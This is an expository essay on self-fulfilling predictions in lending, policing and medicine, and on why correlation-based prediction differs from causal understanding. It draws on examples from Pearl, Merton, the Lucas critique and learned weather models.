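# Self-fulfilling predictions in data-driven decision systems, and why prediction differs from causal understanding

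## Prediction, explanation and self-fulfilling prophecy

A self-fulfilling prediction comes true because people or systems acted on it. The classic example is a rumour that ruins a sound bank. The idea now has more practical importance because hospitals, lenders, schools and police forces use statistical predictions to decide whom to treat, refuse or help, and where to patrol. Many of these predictions rest on correlations in past records, without an explanation of what causes the outcomes. This creates two problems that are easy to confuse. First, a correlation can predict an outcome very well and still be useless for working out how to change it. Second, acting on a prediction may alter the outcome, sometimes in a way that makes a poor prediction look good.

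### Reading the needle and moving it

When air pressure over a region drops, a barometer's needle falls and a storm often follows. Anyone who watches the needle can predict the storm, but nobody can cause one by pushing the needle down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) uses this example, from a 1969 paper by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, to show what goes wrong if one defines a cause as whatever regularly comes before its effect.

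Pushing the needle is an intervention, an action that sets a variable's value, whereas a forecaster only observes it. Explanation differs from both prediction and intervention. The philosopher Carl Hempel held that to explain an event is to derive it from laws and circumstances, and so to show that one should have expected it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* discusses a stock objection to this view. Given the angle of the sun and the laws of light, one can derive a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, as well as the shadow's length from the height. But the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall, since the pole causes the shadow and not the reverse.

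Pearl's *Causal inference in statistics* (2009) gives a notation for the difference between prediction and causal understanding. The ordinary conditional probability P(Y | X) is the probability of Y among cases where X happens to hold, while P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y if somebody enforced X on every case.

An invented example shows how much the two probabilities can differ. Suppose that pressure is low on 200 days out of 1,000, and that storms follow on 70% of the low-pressure days and 5% of the others, or 180 days in all. The barometer's needle sometimes sticks, so it matches the pressure on only 90% of low-pressure days and 90% of the others. The needle then reads low on 260 days (180 with low pressure, 80 without), and storms follow on 130 of them. So P(storm | needle low) is 50%, against about 7% when the needle reads high. If somebody instead holds the needle down for all 1,000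 days, the pressure is unaffected and the same 180 storms occur. P(storm | do(needle low)) is therefore 18%, the same as the storm rate with no barometer.

The "do" needs a strict definition. If someone checks the pressure first and pushes the barometer needle only when the pressure is falling, pushes will be correlated with storms even though they do not cause them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* therefore describes an intervention as a "surgical" change, which can affect the outcome only through the variable it sets. Tossing a coin to decide when to push would make the pushes independent of the pressure. Randomizing is not always enough, however, because a patient may recover as a result of a doctor handing over a pill even though the drug in it did nothing.

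In the barometer case, air pressure is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables vary together. The correlation between the needle and the storm is spurious, meaning that it does not reflect an effect of one on the other, so moving the needle does not change the chance of a storm. The correlation disappears among days with the same pressure; storms follow on 70% of low-pressure days whether or not the needle has stuck.

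Pearl argues that data alone cannot reveal this structure, however large the sample, because confounding is not a statistical concept and no one can define it from the joint distribution of the observed variables. Weather records, for example, would show the same pattern of dependence if moving the barometer's needle changed the pressure and the pressure then brought the storm. We can rule out that explanation because we know how barometers work. Records detailed enough to show that the pressure changes before the needle moves would help, but only if we also assume that nothing unrecorded drives both. In Pearl's account, every causal conclusion from observational data depends on some causal assumption that those data cannot test.

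### Scores, thresholds and actions

A data-driven decision system uses a score and a threshold to choose an action. For example, a lender's model might use the records of earlier borrowers to estimate each applicant's probability of default. If the estimate is above 20%, the lender refuses the loan or charges more for it. The score estimates P(default | what the lender knows about the applicant). To know how charging more will affect the risk of default, the lender needs P(default | what the lender knows, do(charge more)), which it cannot reliably estimate from the old records unless somebody has varied the charge in a way that permits a fair comparison.

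Evaluations of such scores often measure calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a rain forecast is well calibrated, it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Discrimination is how well a score ranks cases with the outcome above cases without it. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots true alarms against false ones, which is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. If a credit score has an AUC of 0.8, then 80% of the time a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, counting ties as half.

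Anyone can compute calibration and AUC from a list of scores and outcomes, so both measures are purely associational in Pearl's sense. A forecaster who used the invented barometer to announce a 50% chance of a storm when the needle read low and 7% when it read high would be almost perfectly calibrated, with an AUC of about 0.78, but would have no means of preventing a storm. This limitation matters when a decision is supposed to change the predicted outcome, but not when someone is only deciding whether to take in the washing.

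### Merton's bank

Bank depositors, unlike storms, respond to predictions about them. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) gave this phenomenon its name and its best-known parable. In 1932, the Last National Bank is flourishing. One Wednesday, its president notices factory workers queuing at the tellers' windows, though they are not usually paid until Saturday. They have heard a rumour that the bank is insolvent. Its assets are fairly liquid, but it can still fail if enough frightened depositors withdraw their money. The sight of the queue frightens more of them, and by the end of Thursday the bank is insolvent.

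Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit does not depend on what astronomers predict about it. In his definition, a self-fulfilling prophecy begins as "a false definition of the situation" and evokes "a new behavior which makes the originally false conception come true". He also explained that the error lasts because the prophet can cite what happened as proof of having been right from the start.

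Merton invented the bank to help explain American racism. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that they were strikebreakers. Because they were shut out of the unions and many jobs, thousands of Black workers took work from employers whose workers were on strike, which then served as evidence for keeping them out. As evidence that the exclusion came first, Merton noted that strikebreaking by Black workers virtually disappeared in industries whose unions admitted them. This before-and-after comparison doesn't control for other changes in those industries, but it is at least the right sort of evidence.

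Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, is more doubtful about another of Merton's examples, the belief that Black children were less intelligent, which was used to justify spending less on their schools. If white officials had come to believe the children equally able, and nothing else had changed, they might still have refused to pay for equal schools. In that case the belief was a rationalisation for hatred and fear, and the hostility did the damage. For Biggs, a belief is self-fulfilling only if a different belief would have led to a different outcome. The same test applies to a computed score. If a lender would have rejected an applicant whatever the score, the score did not cause what followed from the rejection.

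The opposite of a self-fulfilling prediction is a self-defeating one, which prevents its own outcome because people or systems act on it. Merton called this the "suicidal prophecy" and discussed it only in a footnote. In medicine, preventing the predicted outcome is often the purpose of the prediction. Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, gives the example of a patient whose genetic test shows a raised risk of breast cancer and who has the breast tissue removed, so the cancer cannot develop there. Any prediction that influences its own outcome, in either direction, is called a performative prediction. Philosophers tend to call such predictions reflexive.

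### What has to happen for a prediction to fulfil itself

Merton's definition suits rumours better than credit scores, because a credit score need not be announced or false. In *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, King and Mertens (2023) redefine the concept for predictions made for practical purposes and identify four elements. Credit scoring, one of their examples, can illustrate them.

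First, somebody has to treat the prediction as credible, for reasons that may have little to do with evidence. A loan officer may trust the score because the vendor has a good reputation, other lenders use it, no other forecast is available, or the application form has a box for it. Then somebody has to use the prediction, in this case by charging the applicant more. Use can be as slight as a teacher forming an expectation about a pupil or a computer storing a prediction for later reference.

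Third, the use of the prediction must be able to affect the system it is about. Higher payments make a household with little money to spare more likely to default, whereas using a prediction about Halley's comet does not affect the comet. Finally, the predicted outcome must occur because the prediction was used. If the borrower struggles but makes the payments, the prediction has influenced events without fulfilling itself.

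King and Mertens quote the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who criticized credit scores in general on the grounds that labeling someone a bad risk raises that person's costs and so makes eventual insolvency more likely. The mechanism is plausible, but the definition doesn't establish how large the effect is or how often it causes someone to default.

The four elements overlap, as King and Mertens concede. Using a prediction as a prediction requires giving it some credence, and an outcome cannot follow from that use unless the system is sensitive to it. The definition could be shortened to a prediction whose outcome comes about because of how somebody used it. The longer version is more useful because each element can be checked separately in a real case.

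### The thing or its measurement, the outcome or its route

A prediction can come true by changing the thing it is about or by changing only how people measure that thing. Suppose a teacher hears that a pupil will do well. The teacher may set harder exercises, and the pupil may learn more from them. King and Mertens call this substantive sensitivity. Or the teacher may teach as before but mark the pupil's essays more kindly, which is interpretive sensitivity. Kind marking can fulfil a loosely worded prediction, such as "will succeed", much more easily than a specific one, such as "will answer forty of fifty multiple-choice questions correctly". Predictions of recorded crime can also easily come true through changes in measurement, since extra patrols can raise the number of recorded offences in a district where residents behave exactly as before.

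Biggs would not count the teacher's kind marking as a self-fulfilling prophecy. On Biggs's account, the pupil must actually become what the teacher believed, and a teacher who only sees what they expected to see is showing confirmation bias. This is a reasonable reading of the word "fulfil". For data-driven systems, however, King and Mertens's wider usage seems better, because whoever builds the next model will have only the recorded marks and arrest reports, and no more accurate data.

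Their other distinction concerns what would have happened without the prediction. Mertens explains it through two imaginary coma patients, Avery and Blake. Tests indicate a poor outcome for both, so the doctors withdraw life support and both die. The prediction was transformative for Blake, who would otherwise have lived without severe disability, because it changed the outcome. It was operative for Avery, who would have died anyway, because it still caused the death, though by a different route.

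Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy excludes outcomes that would have happened anyway, since the prognosis for Avery was never false. Biggs's test excludes them too, since Avery would have died even if the belief had been different. Mertens argues that such predictions can still be self-fulfilling, just as a blow that kills a boxer is still the cause of death if the boxer's heart would have failed moments later. King and Mertens do exclude what they call a self-securing prophecy, in which the prediction guarantees the result without producing it. An example is a teacher who is prepared to mark a pupil kindly, but doesn't need to because the pupil's work is so good.

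The boxer example is less decisive than Mertens's practical argument that nobody at the bedside can tell Avery from Blake. Once the doctors have withdrawn life support, they can no longer observe what would have happened had they continued it, so nobody could apply a definition that covers only Blake to a particular patient after the event. Including cases like Avery's has a drawback, however. These operative cases do not change how many people die, so a trial that compares deaths with and without the prediction will detect only the transformative ones. Measuring the harm a prediction does therefore requires counting cases like Blake's, while both kinds matter when judging how good the test is.

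### Errors without error signals

King and Mertens illustrate this problem with a thought experiment about police captains. Each captain receives daily forecasts of where crime will be high, but none of them knows that a software bug has made the forecasts essentially random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted places. The officers record more offences there than they otherwise would have, and after a month the forecasts look good. Another captain uses the forecasts only to share out the hard beats fairly, without changing how heavily officers patrol any area, finds no match between forecast and crime, and begins to question the forecasts. A third sends officers away from the predicted places to spare them stress, finds even less recorded crime there than elsewhere, and also learns that something is wrong. All three had equally worthless forecasts, but only the first captain,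 whose use of them was self-fulfilling, got no warning, or at most a faint one. King and Mertens call such mistakes "errors without error signals".

The usual measures of a score's quality do not show whether its predictions were self-fulfilling. In another invented example, 1,000 borrowers each have a 10% chance of default at the ordinary interest rate, and a broken score labels 500 of them risky at random. If the lender charges those 500 more, and the extra cost doubles their chance of default, about 100 of them will default, compared with about 50 of the rest. The score will then have an AUC of about 0.60, although random labels would be expected to have an AUC of 0.5 if they did not affect defaults. If the score had assigned a 20% chance of default to the risky group and 10% to the others, it would also be perfectly calibrated. About half of the 100 defaulters in the risky group would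 have defaulted at the ordinary rate too, but the lender's records do not show which ones.

Acting on a wrong prediction sometimes reveals the error. Mertens describes a patient who starts to breathe unaided after doctors remove the ventilator, expecting death. The error is obvious in this case, but only because removing the ventilator did not have its expected effect. Biggs's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy requires that at least some of those involved mistake the direction of cause and effect. The doctors in Mertens's cases, however, may know that their decision will make the prognosis come true and still never find out whether it was right. King and Mertens propose a comparison group for which nobody uses the prediction, but they add that organisations often want to act on their predictions before anyone can run such a study.

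## What a physicist's model adds to a forecast

Statisticians call almost any formula fitted to data a model. Physicists usually reserve the word for a small set of variables that describe the state of a system, together with a law for how that state changes and a range of conditions in which the law holds.

A forecaster with a stopwatch and no theory could time a metre-long pendulum, find that each full swing takes two seconds, and predict the next hundred swings very well. The physicist's model has two state variables, the pendulum's angle and its speed, and a law for how gravity changes the speed at each angle. For small swings, the law gives a period of 2π√(L/g), where L is the length and g is the strength of gravity. This matches the stopwatch, and it also gives the period under changed conditions, which the readings alone can't. If someone cuts the string to a quarter of its length,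 the period halves. On the Moon, each swing of the original pendulum would take almost five seconds. But if the pendulum is released from horizontal, the swings are too large for the formula, and the true period is about 18% longer than the formula gives.

Part of building a physical model is choosing its variables. A pendulum model leaves out the bob's colour because it has no effect, and its mass because it cancels out of the equations. Such a model is also causal, because a physicist can use it to work out the effect of an action that nobody has taken yet.

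### From Ptolemy to Newton

Ptolemy, an astronomer in second-century Alexandria, described each planet as moving on a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre travels around a larger circle. The scheme predicted planetary positions well enough that astronomers used it for about 1,400 years. But enough epicycles can reproduce almost any repeating path, so a good fit is little evidence about what moves the planets.

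Johannes Kepler had Tycho Brahe's much better observations. Kepler gave up on a circular orbit for Mars because it missed some of them by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width, and in 1609 he published an elliptical one. Ten years later he published a rule linking the planets: the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. Jupiter, for example, is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and its year is 11.9 times as long.

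Much of Kepler's achievement was finding the right variables. His raw data were directions in the sky, seen from a moving Earth, and contained no distances from the Sun. Centuries later, a computer program called BACON rediscovered the period rule from a table of distances and periods, but its programmers had already chosen those two variables.

Kepler's rule is still a pattern, though a very compact one. Under Isaac Newton's law of 1687, every body attracts every other with a force that grows with their masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. Newton could not experiment on planets, but the same law covered objects near the ground. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, and it accelerates towards the Earth about 1/3,600 as fast as a falling stone, as an inverse-square force requires.

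Kepler's rule follows from Newton's law, to a very good approximation, and its constant depends on the Sun's mass. We can therefore calculate what would happen if that mass doubled overnight. The Earth, still moving at its old speed, would drop into a long ellipse, pass the Sun at a third of its present distance, and complete a year in about 141 days. No table of past positions contains this answer. Researchers have trained neural networks on orbits to see whether the networks learn the law or only the paths.

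Newton's law also let astronomers infer a body that nobody had identified. Uranus kept straying from its calculated path, so Urbain Le Verrier worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to pull it off course, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that place. Le Verrier later tried the same approach on Mercury, whose orbit was also slightly off, and predicted a planet that does not exist. Mercury's orbit lies outside the range where Newton's law is accurate enough, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the discrepancy.

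### The claim that correlation is enough

In *The End of Theory* (2008), Anderson, then the editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, argued that large amounts of data were making explanatory models unnecessary. One of his examples was biology, where the dominant and recessive genes taught in school had turned out to be a great simplification. The more biologists learned, he wrote, the further they seemed to be from a model that could explain what they saw. He argued that with petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), scientists could say "Correlation is enough" and let algorithms look for patterns without hypotheses.

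A forecast, unlike an intervention, can rely on something that isn't a cause, as a barometer predicts storms without causing them. But Hosni and Vulpiani (2017) argue in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data* that even forecasting from data alone needs two assumptions that its advocates seldom state: that similar situations have similar consequences, and that systems will keep behaving as they have. In their view, predictive policing makes both assumptions when it treats a disposition to commit crimes as a lasting trait of people with certain features.

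The simplest way to forecast from these assumptions is the method of analogues. The forecaster searches the record for a past state close to today's and predicts that what happened next will happen again. If the closest match to today's weather is 3 March 1987, the forecast for tomorrow is the weather of 4 March 1987. The method works without equations, provided the record contains a good match.

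Suppose a match must be within about 5% of each variable's range. Dividing each range into 20 slots gives 20³ = 8,000 boxes for three variables. If the system visits all the boxes about equally often, a random past state has a 1 in 8,000 chance of being in today's box, so the record needs about 8,000 states to contain one match on average. More precisely, the mathematician Mark Kac proved that the average time a system takes to return to a region is inversely proportional to the probability of finding it there. With precision ε and D variables, the required record therefore grows as (1/ε)^D.

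At four records a day, collecting 8,000 states takes five and a half years. Ten variables with 20 values each have 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, possible states, which would take seven billion years to collect.

Real systems are often easier than this, because their variables tend to move together. The amount of data needed depends on the effective number of variables, which can be much smaller than the number on the list. Hosni and Vulpiani give the example of a simplified climate model with about 20 variables, devised by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. With one choice of settings, the effective number was about 3.1, and a record of around 100 states was enough to find a match within 1%. With another, it was about 6.6, and the record needed at least a billion states. The formula would have given far larger numbers in both cases, so it is a poor guide to the absolute amount of data. But it does predict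 the ratio between them, since 3.5 extra variables at 1% precision should multiply the data needed by ten million.

In a chaotic system, two nearly identical states soon develop differently, so even an excellent analogue is useful only for a while. But Hosni and Vulpiani argue that when nobody knows the law, the shortage of analogues is a more serious obstacle than chaos. Tides are chaotic, for instance, but people have long predicted them from past records because only a few effective variables matter. Theory helped with tides as well. Lord Kelvin's nineteenth-century tide-predicting machine added up waves, taking their sizes from local records and their frequencies from the known motions of the Moon and Sun.

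Often the forecaster doesn't know which variables make up the state. The mathematician Floris Takens proved that a long enough record of one measured quantity can reveal the others if the system is deterministic and has a finite number of variables. In practice, according to Hosni and Vulpiani, the method fails when the effective number of variables exceeds about five or six.

Succi and Coveney (2018), in *Big Data*, add two statistical objections. The usual rule is that halving an error takes four times as much data, but this assumes that observations are independent and extreme values are rare. In turbulence, finance and other systems whose parts strongly affect one another, rare events carry much of the information, and halving the error in a measure dominated by them could take 256 times as much data. They also argue that false correlations multiply faster than true ones as a dataset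 grows. This is clearest when the dataset gains new variables. A thousand unrelated variables form 499,500 pairs, about 25,000 of which will pass a conventional 5% significance test by chance. Adding more cases would eliminate such chance correlations, but not a correlation produced by a confounder.

### Richardson's forecast

In a 1922 book, Lewis Fry Richardson, who pioneered numerical weather forecasting, proposed calculating the weather from the current state of the atmosphere and the equations for moving air and heat, instead of relying on analogues. His trial forecast, worked out by hand for a day in May 1910, failed badly. It had the pressure over part of Germany rising by 145 hectopascals in six hours, more than the difference between a fine day and the centre of a severe hurricane, but the actual pressure hardly changed.

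The equations were correct, but as Hosni and Vulpiani explain, they included fast waves as well as the slow movements that make up the weather. The fast waves hardly matter to the weather, but they swamped the calculation. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the meteorologist Jule Charney replaced the equations with "effective equations" that left the fast waves out. A computer could then advance the forecast in much larger time steps, and their group produced the first computer forecasts in 1950.

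The history of weather forecasting suggests that somebody had to know which processes mattered at the scale of a weather map. Charney and von Neumann removed detail from the equations and kept the observations. Forecasters eventually returned to equations much like Richardson's, once they had faster computers and knew how to adjust the starting data to prevent spurious waves. This history alone may not be enough to support Hosni and Vulpiani's stronger conclusion that, beyond a certain point, more data makes weather forecasts worse.

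### Weather models that learn from data

Since about 2022, neural networks have made Anderson's claim look much stronger than it did when Hosni and Vulpiani replied to it. A typical network has no equations of motion written into it. It learns from decades of global weather data to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses each prediction as the input for the next to forecast up to 15 days ahead.

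The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs a leading physics-based model, put its learned model, AIFS, into full operation in February 2025. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS had errors 5 to 15% lower than the physics-based model for most variables. It also predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones substantially better, though it tended to underestimate their strength. The physics-based model still provides much finer detail, with a grid spacing of 9 km compared with 31 km for AIFS. ECMWF upgraded both models together in 2026.

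The US weather agency, NOAA, also runs both kinds. Ocean News' *NOAA Deploys New Generation of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* reports that the agency's learned model uses up to 99.7% less computing than its traditional one. In initial tests, NOAA got its best results by combining both kinds of forecast in one ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of likely outcomes.

These successes show that Hosni and Vulpiani's argument about analogues applies less widely than they thought. The exponential growth in the data required limits forecasters who copy whole past states, but not everyone who learns from data. A typical training period, 1979 to 2017, contains about 57,000 states at four a day, far too few to find a close match to the whole atmosphere. A network probably doesn't need such a match, because tomorrow morning's weather in Ireland depends mainly on what is happening within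 a thousand kilometres or so, and the network can apply what it learned from one weather front to another elsewhere.

Still, most of these networks rely partly on physics. They usually train on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines observations with a physics-based model to fill gaps in the observations. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) notes that learned models mostly depend on such data for both training and starting conditions. It also reports that building physical constraints into AIFS substantially improved its rain forecasts.

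It is less clear whether this help is necessary. *AI-DOP*, by Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, describes a network that learns directly from observations, without ERA5. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains that by November 2026 a prototype was producing daily real-time forecasts from the previous 30 hours of readings from satellites, weather stations, ships, aircraft and balloons. ECMWF describes the medium-range forecasts from its earlier experiments as skilful. If such a system matched the best models, that would be strong evidence that good weather forecasts need no physical model at any stage.

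### Storms and oceans outside the record

A physical law can apply to conditions that nobody has observed, so extreme weather is a good place to compare physics-based models with learned ones. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test with a learned model called FourCastNet. They removed almost all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above, on a scale that ends at 5, from its training data and then tested it on 20 Category 5 storms. It failed badly. When a forecast began with the storm already stronger than anything tropical in the training data, the model predicted that the storm would weaken. A version that had lost the same amount of data at random did fairly well, so the smaller dataset did not cause the failure.

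The model trained without strong cyclones forecast ordinary global weather as well as the others, so its average scores did not reveal the problem. It did better when Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, which suggests that it could transfer some of what it learned from another. Even the model trained on all the data, which forecast storms fairly well, violated a basic physical balance between wind and pressure near their centres.

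*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in real weather records. It compared three leading learned models with ECMWF's physics-based model on weather from 2020, including about 163,000 local heat records. The learned models were mostly more accurate on average, but the physics-based model was more accurate for record heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast range. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts were softly capped near the most extreme value in their training data.

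Those older models each issue a single forecast. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested newer ones that produce ensembles. On 41 tropical cyclones from 2025, a model called FGN gave better probabilities for the storm's location than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in about 90% of cases, although the peak winds it predicted were still too weak. The result is a major practical success, but it tests extrapolation less severely because nobody had removed comparable storms from the training data. Sun and colleagues also point out that a cyclone's track depends largely on surrounding winds that are not rare.

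There is also evidence that learned models can sometimes go beyond their training range. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a rainfall generator that was trained without the most extreme storms but still produced many in the excluded range. This does not contradict the cyclone experiment, because generating plausible storms is easier than forecasting what a particular storm will do.

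The most relevant way to test for causal understanding, as opposed to prediction, is to change something on purpose. *AI and climate modeling update* (Gavin, 2026), a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, describes a project that tests how learned models of the atmosphere respond to uniformly warmer oceans. Models that do well at short-term forecasts give widely differing and mostly unreliable results. Gavin's explanation is that they rely on learned correlations continuing to hold. For example, tomorrow's weather usually resembles today's, so a model that has learned this pattern may fail to warm up when the ocean suddenly does.

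One proposed remedy is to train the networks on physics-based simulations in which ocean temperature changes nearly at random. Random changes break the usual correlations, just as setting a barometer's needle by coin toss would, so a network has a better chance of learning how the ocean affects the air. With a physical model, researchers can simulate experiments that nobody could perform on the real ocean.

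The weather does not react to forecasts, which gives both learned and physics-based weather models a major advantage over systems that score borrowers or direct police patrols. A hurricane warning can prompt an evacuation and change how many people die, but it cannot change the hurricane's path. Forecasters can therefore test a new model on decades of past weather, and they will see within days if a forecast underestimated a storm's strength. Records of defaults and arrests, by contrast, may already contain the effects of earlier predictions.

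## Why an accurate correlation can mislead action

Acting on a correlation can achieve nothing, like pushing down a barometer's needle to change the weather. It can also do harm, because the action may have the opposite effect to the one the correlation suggests. An invented set of school records illustrates this.

Suppose that 400 of a school's 1,000 pupils struggle with their work. Teachers send most of these pupils to a tutor, but few of the others. At the end of the year the results are:

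| | Tutored | Failed | Not tutored | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struggling pupils | 300 | 120 (40%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Other pupils | 60 | 3 (5%) | 540 | 54 (10%) |
| All pupils | 360 | 123 (34%) | 640 | 114 (18%) |

Tutored pupils failed almost twice as often as the rest, which is useful for forecasting. Someone with only the list of tutored pupils could predict a 34% risk of failing for those on it and 18% for the others, and both figures would be well calibrated in a similar year. A model that also included which pupils were struggling would have an AUC of about 0.76.

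Pupils with a tutor failed more often overall than pupils without one, but a head teacher who concluded that tutoring does harm, and cancelled it, would be making a mistake. Among struggling pupils, those with a tutor failed less often than those without, and the same was true among the other pupils. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The confounder is struggling, which makes a pupil more likely both to get a tutor and to fail.

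We can estimate the effect of tutoring by applying the failure rates within each group to the whole school. If everyone had a tutor, 40% of the 400 struggling pupils and 5% of the other 600 would fail, which is 160 + 30 = 190 pupils, or 19%. If nobody had one, 60% and 10% would fail, which is 240 + 60 = 300 pupils, or 30%. At present 237 fail, so cancelling the tutoring would add 63 failures.

This calculation is an example of the adjustment formula:

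P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over all values z

Here Y is failing, X is tutoring and Z is whether the pupil struggles. The ordinary probability P(Y | X = x) combines the same failure rates, but weights them by the mix of struggling and other pupils in the group that received treatment x. Struggling pupils make up 83% of the tutored group but only 16% of the untutored group, which produces the reversal.

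### What the adjustment assumes

The formula works only if, among pupils with the same value of Z, nothing else affects both who gets a tutor and who fails. Kern, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms for reliable decision-making need causal reasoning*, call this assumption unconfoundedness, and the school cannot confirm it from its records.

Suppose tutoring does nothing for struggling pupils, and their chance of failing depends instead on whether their parents make them study. Of the 400, 250 have such parents and fail 30% of the time, while the other 150 fail 70% of the time. If 225 of the first group and 75 of the second get a tutor, 120 of the 300 tutored pupils will fail, and so will 60 of the 100 untutored ones. The table would look the same as it does now, but tutoring would not have caused the 20-point difference among struggling pupils.

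Kern and colleagues list two further assumptions. The first is that every kind of pupil had some chance of either treatment. If the school had tutored all 400 struggling pupils, it would have no 60% figure to put into the formula. The second is that one pupil's result does not depend on who else has a tutor, which could be false if tutoring the whole school meant larger groups.

Adjusting for every recorded variable can also mislead. If the school compared only pupils with the same homework marks in spring, it would hide any good the tutor had done by raising those marks. The school needs a causal model to choose which variables to adjust for. Pearl's "back-door criterion" is a rule for making that choice from a diagram of what causes what.

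### Selection and chance

Selection can create a misleading correlation between two variables that have no common cause. Suppose that half of a lender's 1,000 applicants have a steady income and, independently, half have a guarantor. The chance of default is 4% with a steady income and 20% without, and a guarantor makes no difference. The lender approves anyone who has at least one of the two. Among the 750 approved borrowers, the default rate is 12% for those with a guarantor and 4% for those without one, because everyone without a guarantor needed a steady income to get the loan. A model that learns from these borrowers will treat having a guarantor as a sign of higher risk.

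Earlier decisions also hide some outcomes altogether. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of detained defendants, where nobody finds out whether they would have turned up for trial if released. Earlier decisions can alter the recorded outcomes too. One hospital model rated asthma patients as low-risk because the intensive care they had been getting had improved their outcomes.

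Chance also produces spurious correlations, and Calude and Longo (2016) argue in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* that more data adds to them. They rely mainly on Ramsey theory, which studies how large something must be before a pattern in it becomes unavoidable. Take a row of zeros and ones and look for three identical, evenly spaced digits. The row 01100110 has none. If we add a 0, there are zeros in positions 1, 5 and 9, and if we add a 1 instead, there are ones in positions 3, 6 and 9. All 512 possible rows of nine digits contain such a trio. Van der Waerden's theorem extends this to patterns of any length and any number of symbols, provided the row is long enough, and Ramsey's theorem gives a similar result for relations among the members of a set. An analyst who found an event recurring at regular intervals might take it for a law, even though the length of the record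 had guaranteed some such pattern.

Calude and Longo argue that most correlations in very large databases are spurious, a word they use narrowly for correlations that appear in randomly generated data. They reason that a string of digits is random if no program can compress it much, and that almost all long strings are random.

The theorems are correct, but they do not establish this conclusion about real databases. The patterns they guarantee are very small compared with the data. For example, some sequences of more than two million binary digits do not contain 18 identical digits at equal intervals. More importantly, real databases are not random draws from all possible strings. Calude and Longo quote an average saving of 13.6% for compression in practice, but calculate that a random string of 2,048 binary digits has less than a 1 in 10⁸² chance of being compressible by that much.

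Chance correlations are also fairly easy to detect with a fresh sample. A thousand unrelated variables produce about 25,000 of them, but only about 1,250 would pass the same significance test again, and half of those would have changed direction. A fresh sample does not remove confounding or selection, so I think those are the greater dangers for anyone with plenty of data.

### When a new policy changes the relation

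Even a real causal effect, correctly measured, can mislead if people respond to the policy based on it. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976 against the large statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. Their equations described how people had behaved under earlier policies. But people plan according to the policy they expect, so the equations may not hold under a new one.

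One of Lucas's examples was the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unemployment is 5% when inflation matches expectations and falls by half a point for every point of unexpected inflation. It falls because firms mistake a general rise in prices for extra demand for their own goods. Inflation varies around 2% for years, and everyone expects 2%. In the data, 4% inflation will then go with 4% unemployment, and a model fitted to them will predict that 6% inflation would reduce unemployment to 3%. If the government aims for 6% every year, people will come to expect 6%, and unemployment will return to 5%.

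Surprise inflation lowers unemployment in this example, and nothing confounds the relationship. An experiment that varied inflation at random around 2% would find the same half-point effect. The model fails because it leaves out expectations, which stayed constant over the period used to fit it.

Lucas concluded that a model could be good at short-term forecasting and still be no guide to policy. He proposed deriving people's behaviour from things that a policy does not alter, such as their preferences and the available technology, although preferences may not in fact stay fixed. His critique allows for some relations to hold after a policy changes, and a small change may leave a relation almost intact.

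Scores that affect people's lives can have the same problem. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its questionnaire asks defendants whether they agree with statements such as "A hungry person has a right to steal". A defendant who knows the purpose of the questions has a reason to disagree, so the answers may reveal less than they would if nothing depended on them.

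### Umbrellas and rain dances

Some decisions do not require estimating a causal effect. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) compare two people. One faces a drought and is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance, which requires knowing whether dancing causes rain. The other is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work and only needs to know how likely rain is.

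They express the difference with a payoff π that depends on an action X₀ and an outcome Y. The effect on the payoff of changing the action has two parts:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct value of the action, given the outcome. Calculating it requires a prediction of Y, because an umbrella, for example, is worth more in rain than in sunshine. The rest of the formula is the value the action has through changing the outcome, which requires a causal estimate. This part is zero for umbrellas because they do not affect the rain. A rain dance has no value apart from any rain it brings, so its direct term is zero.

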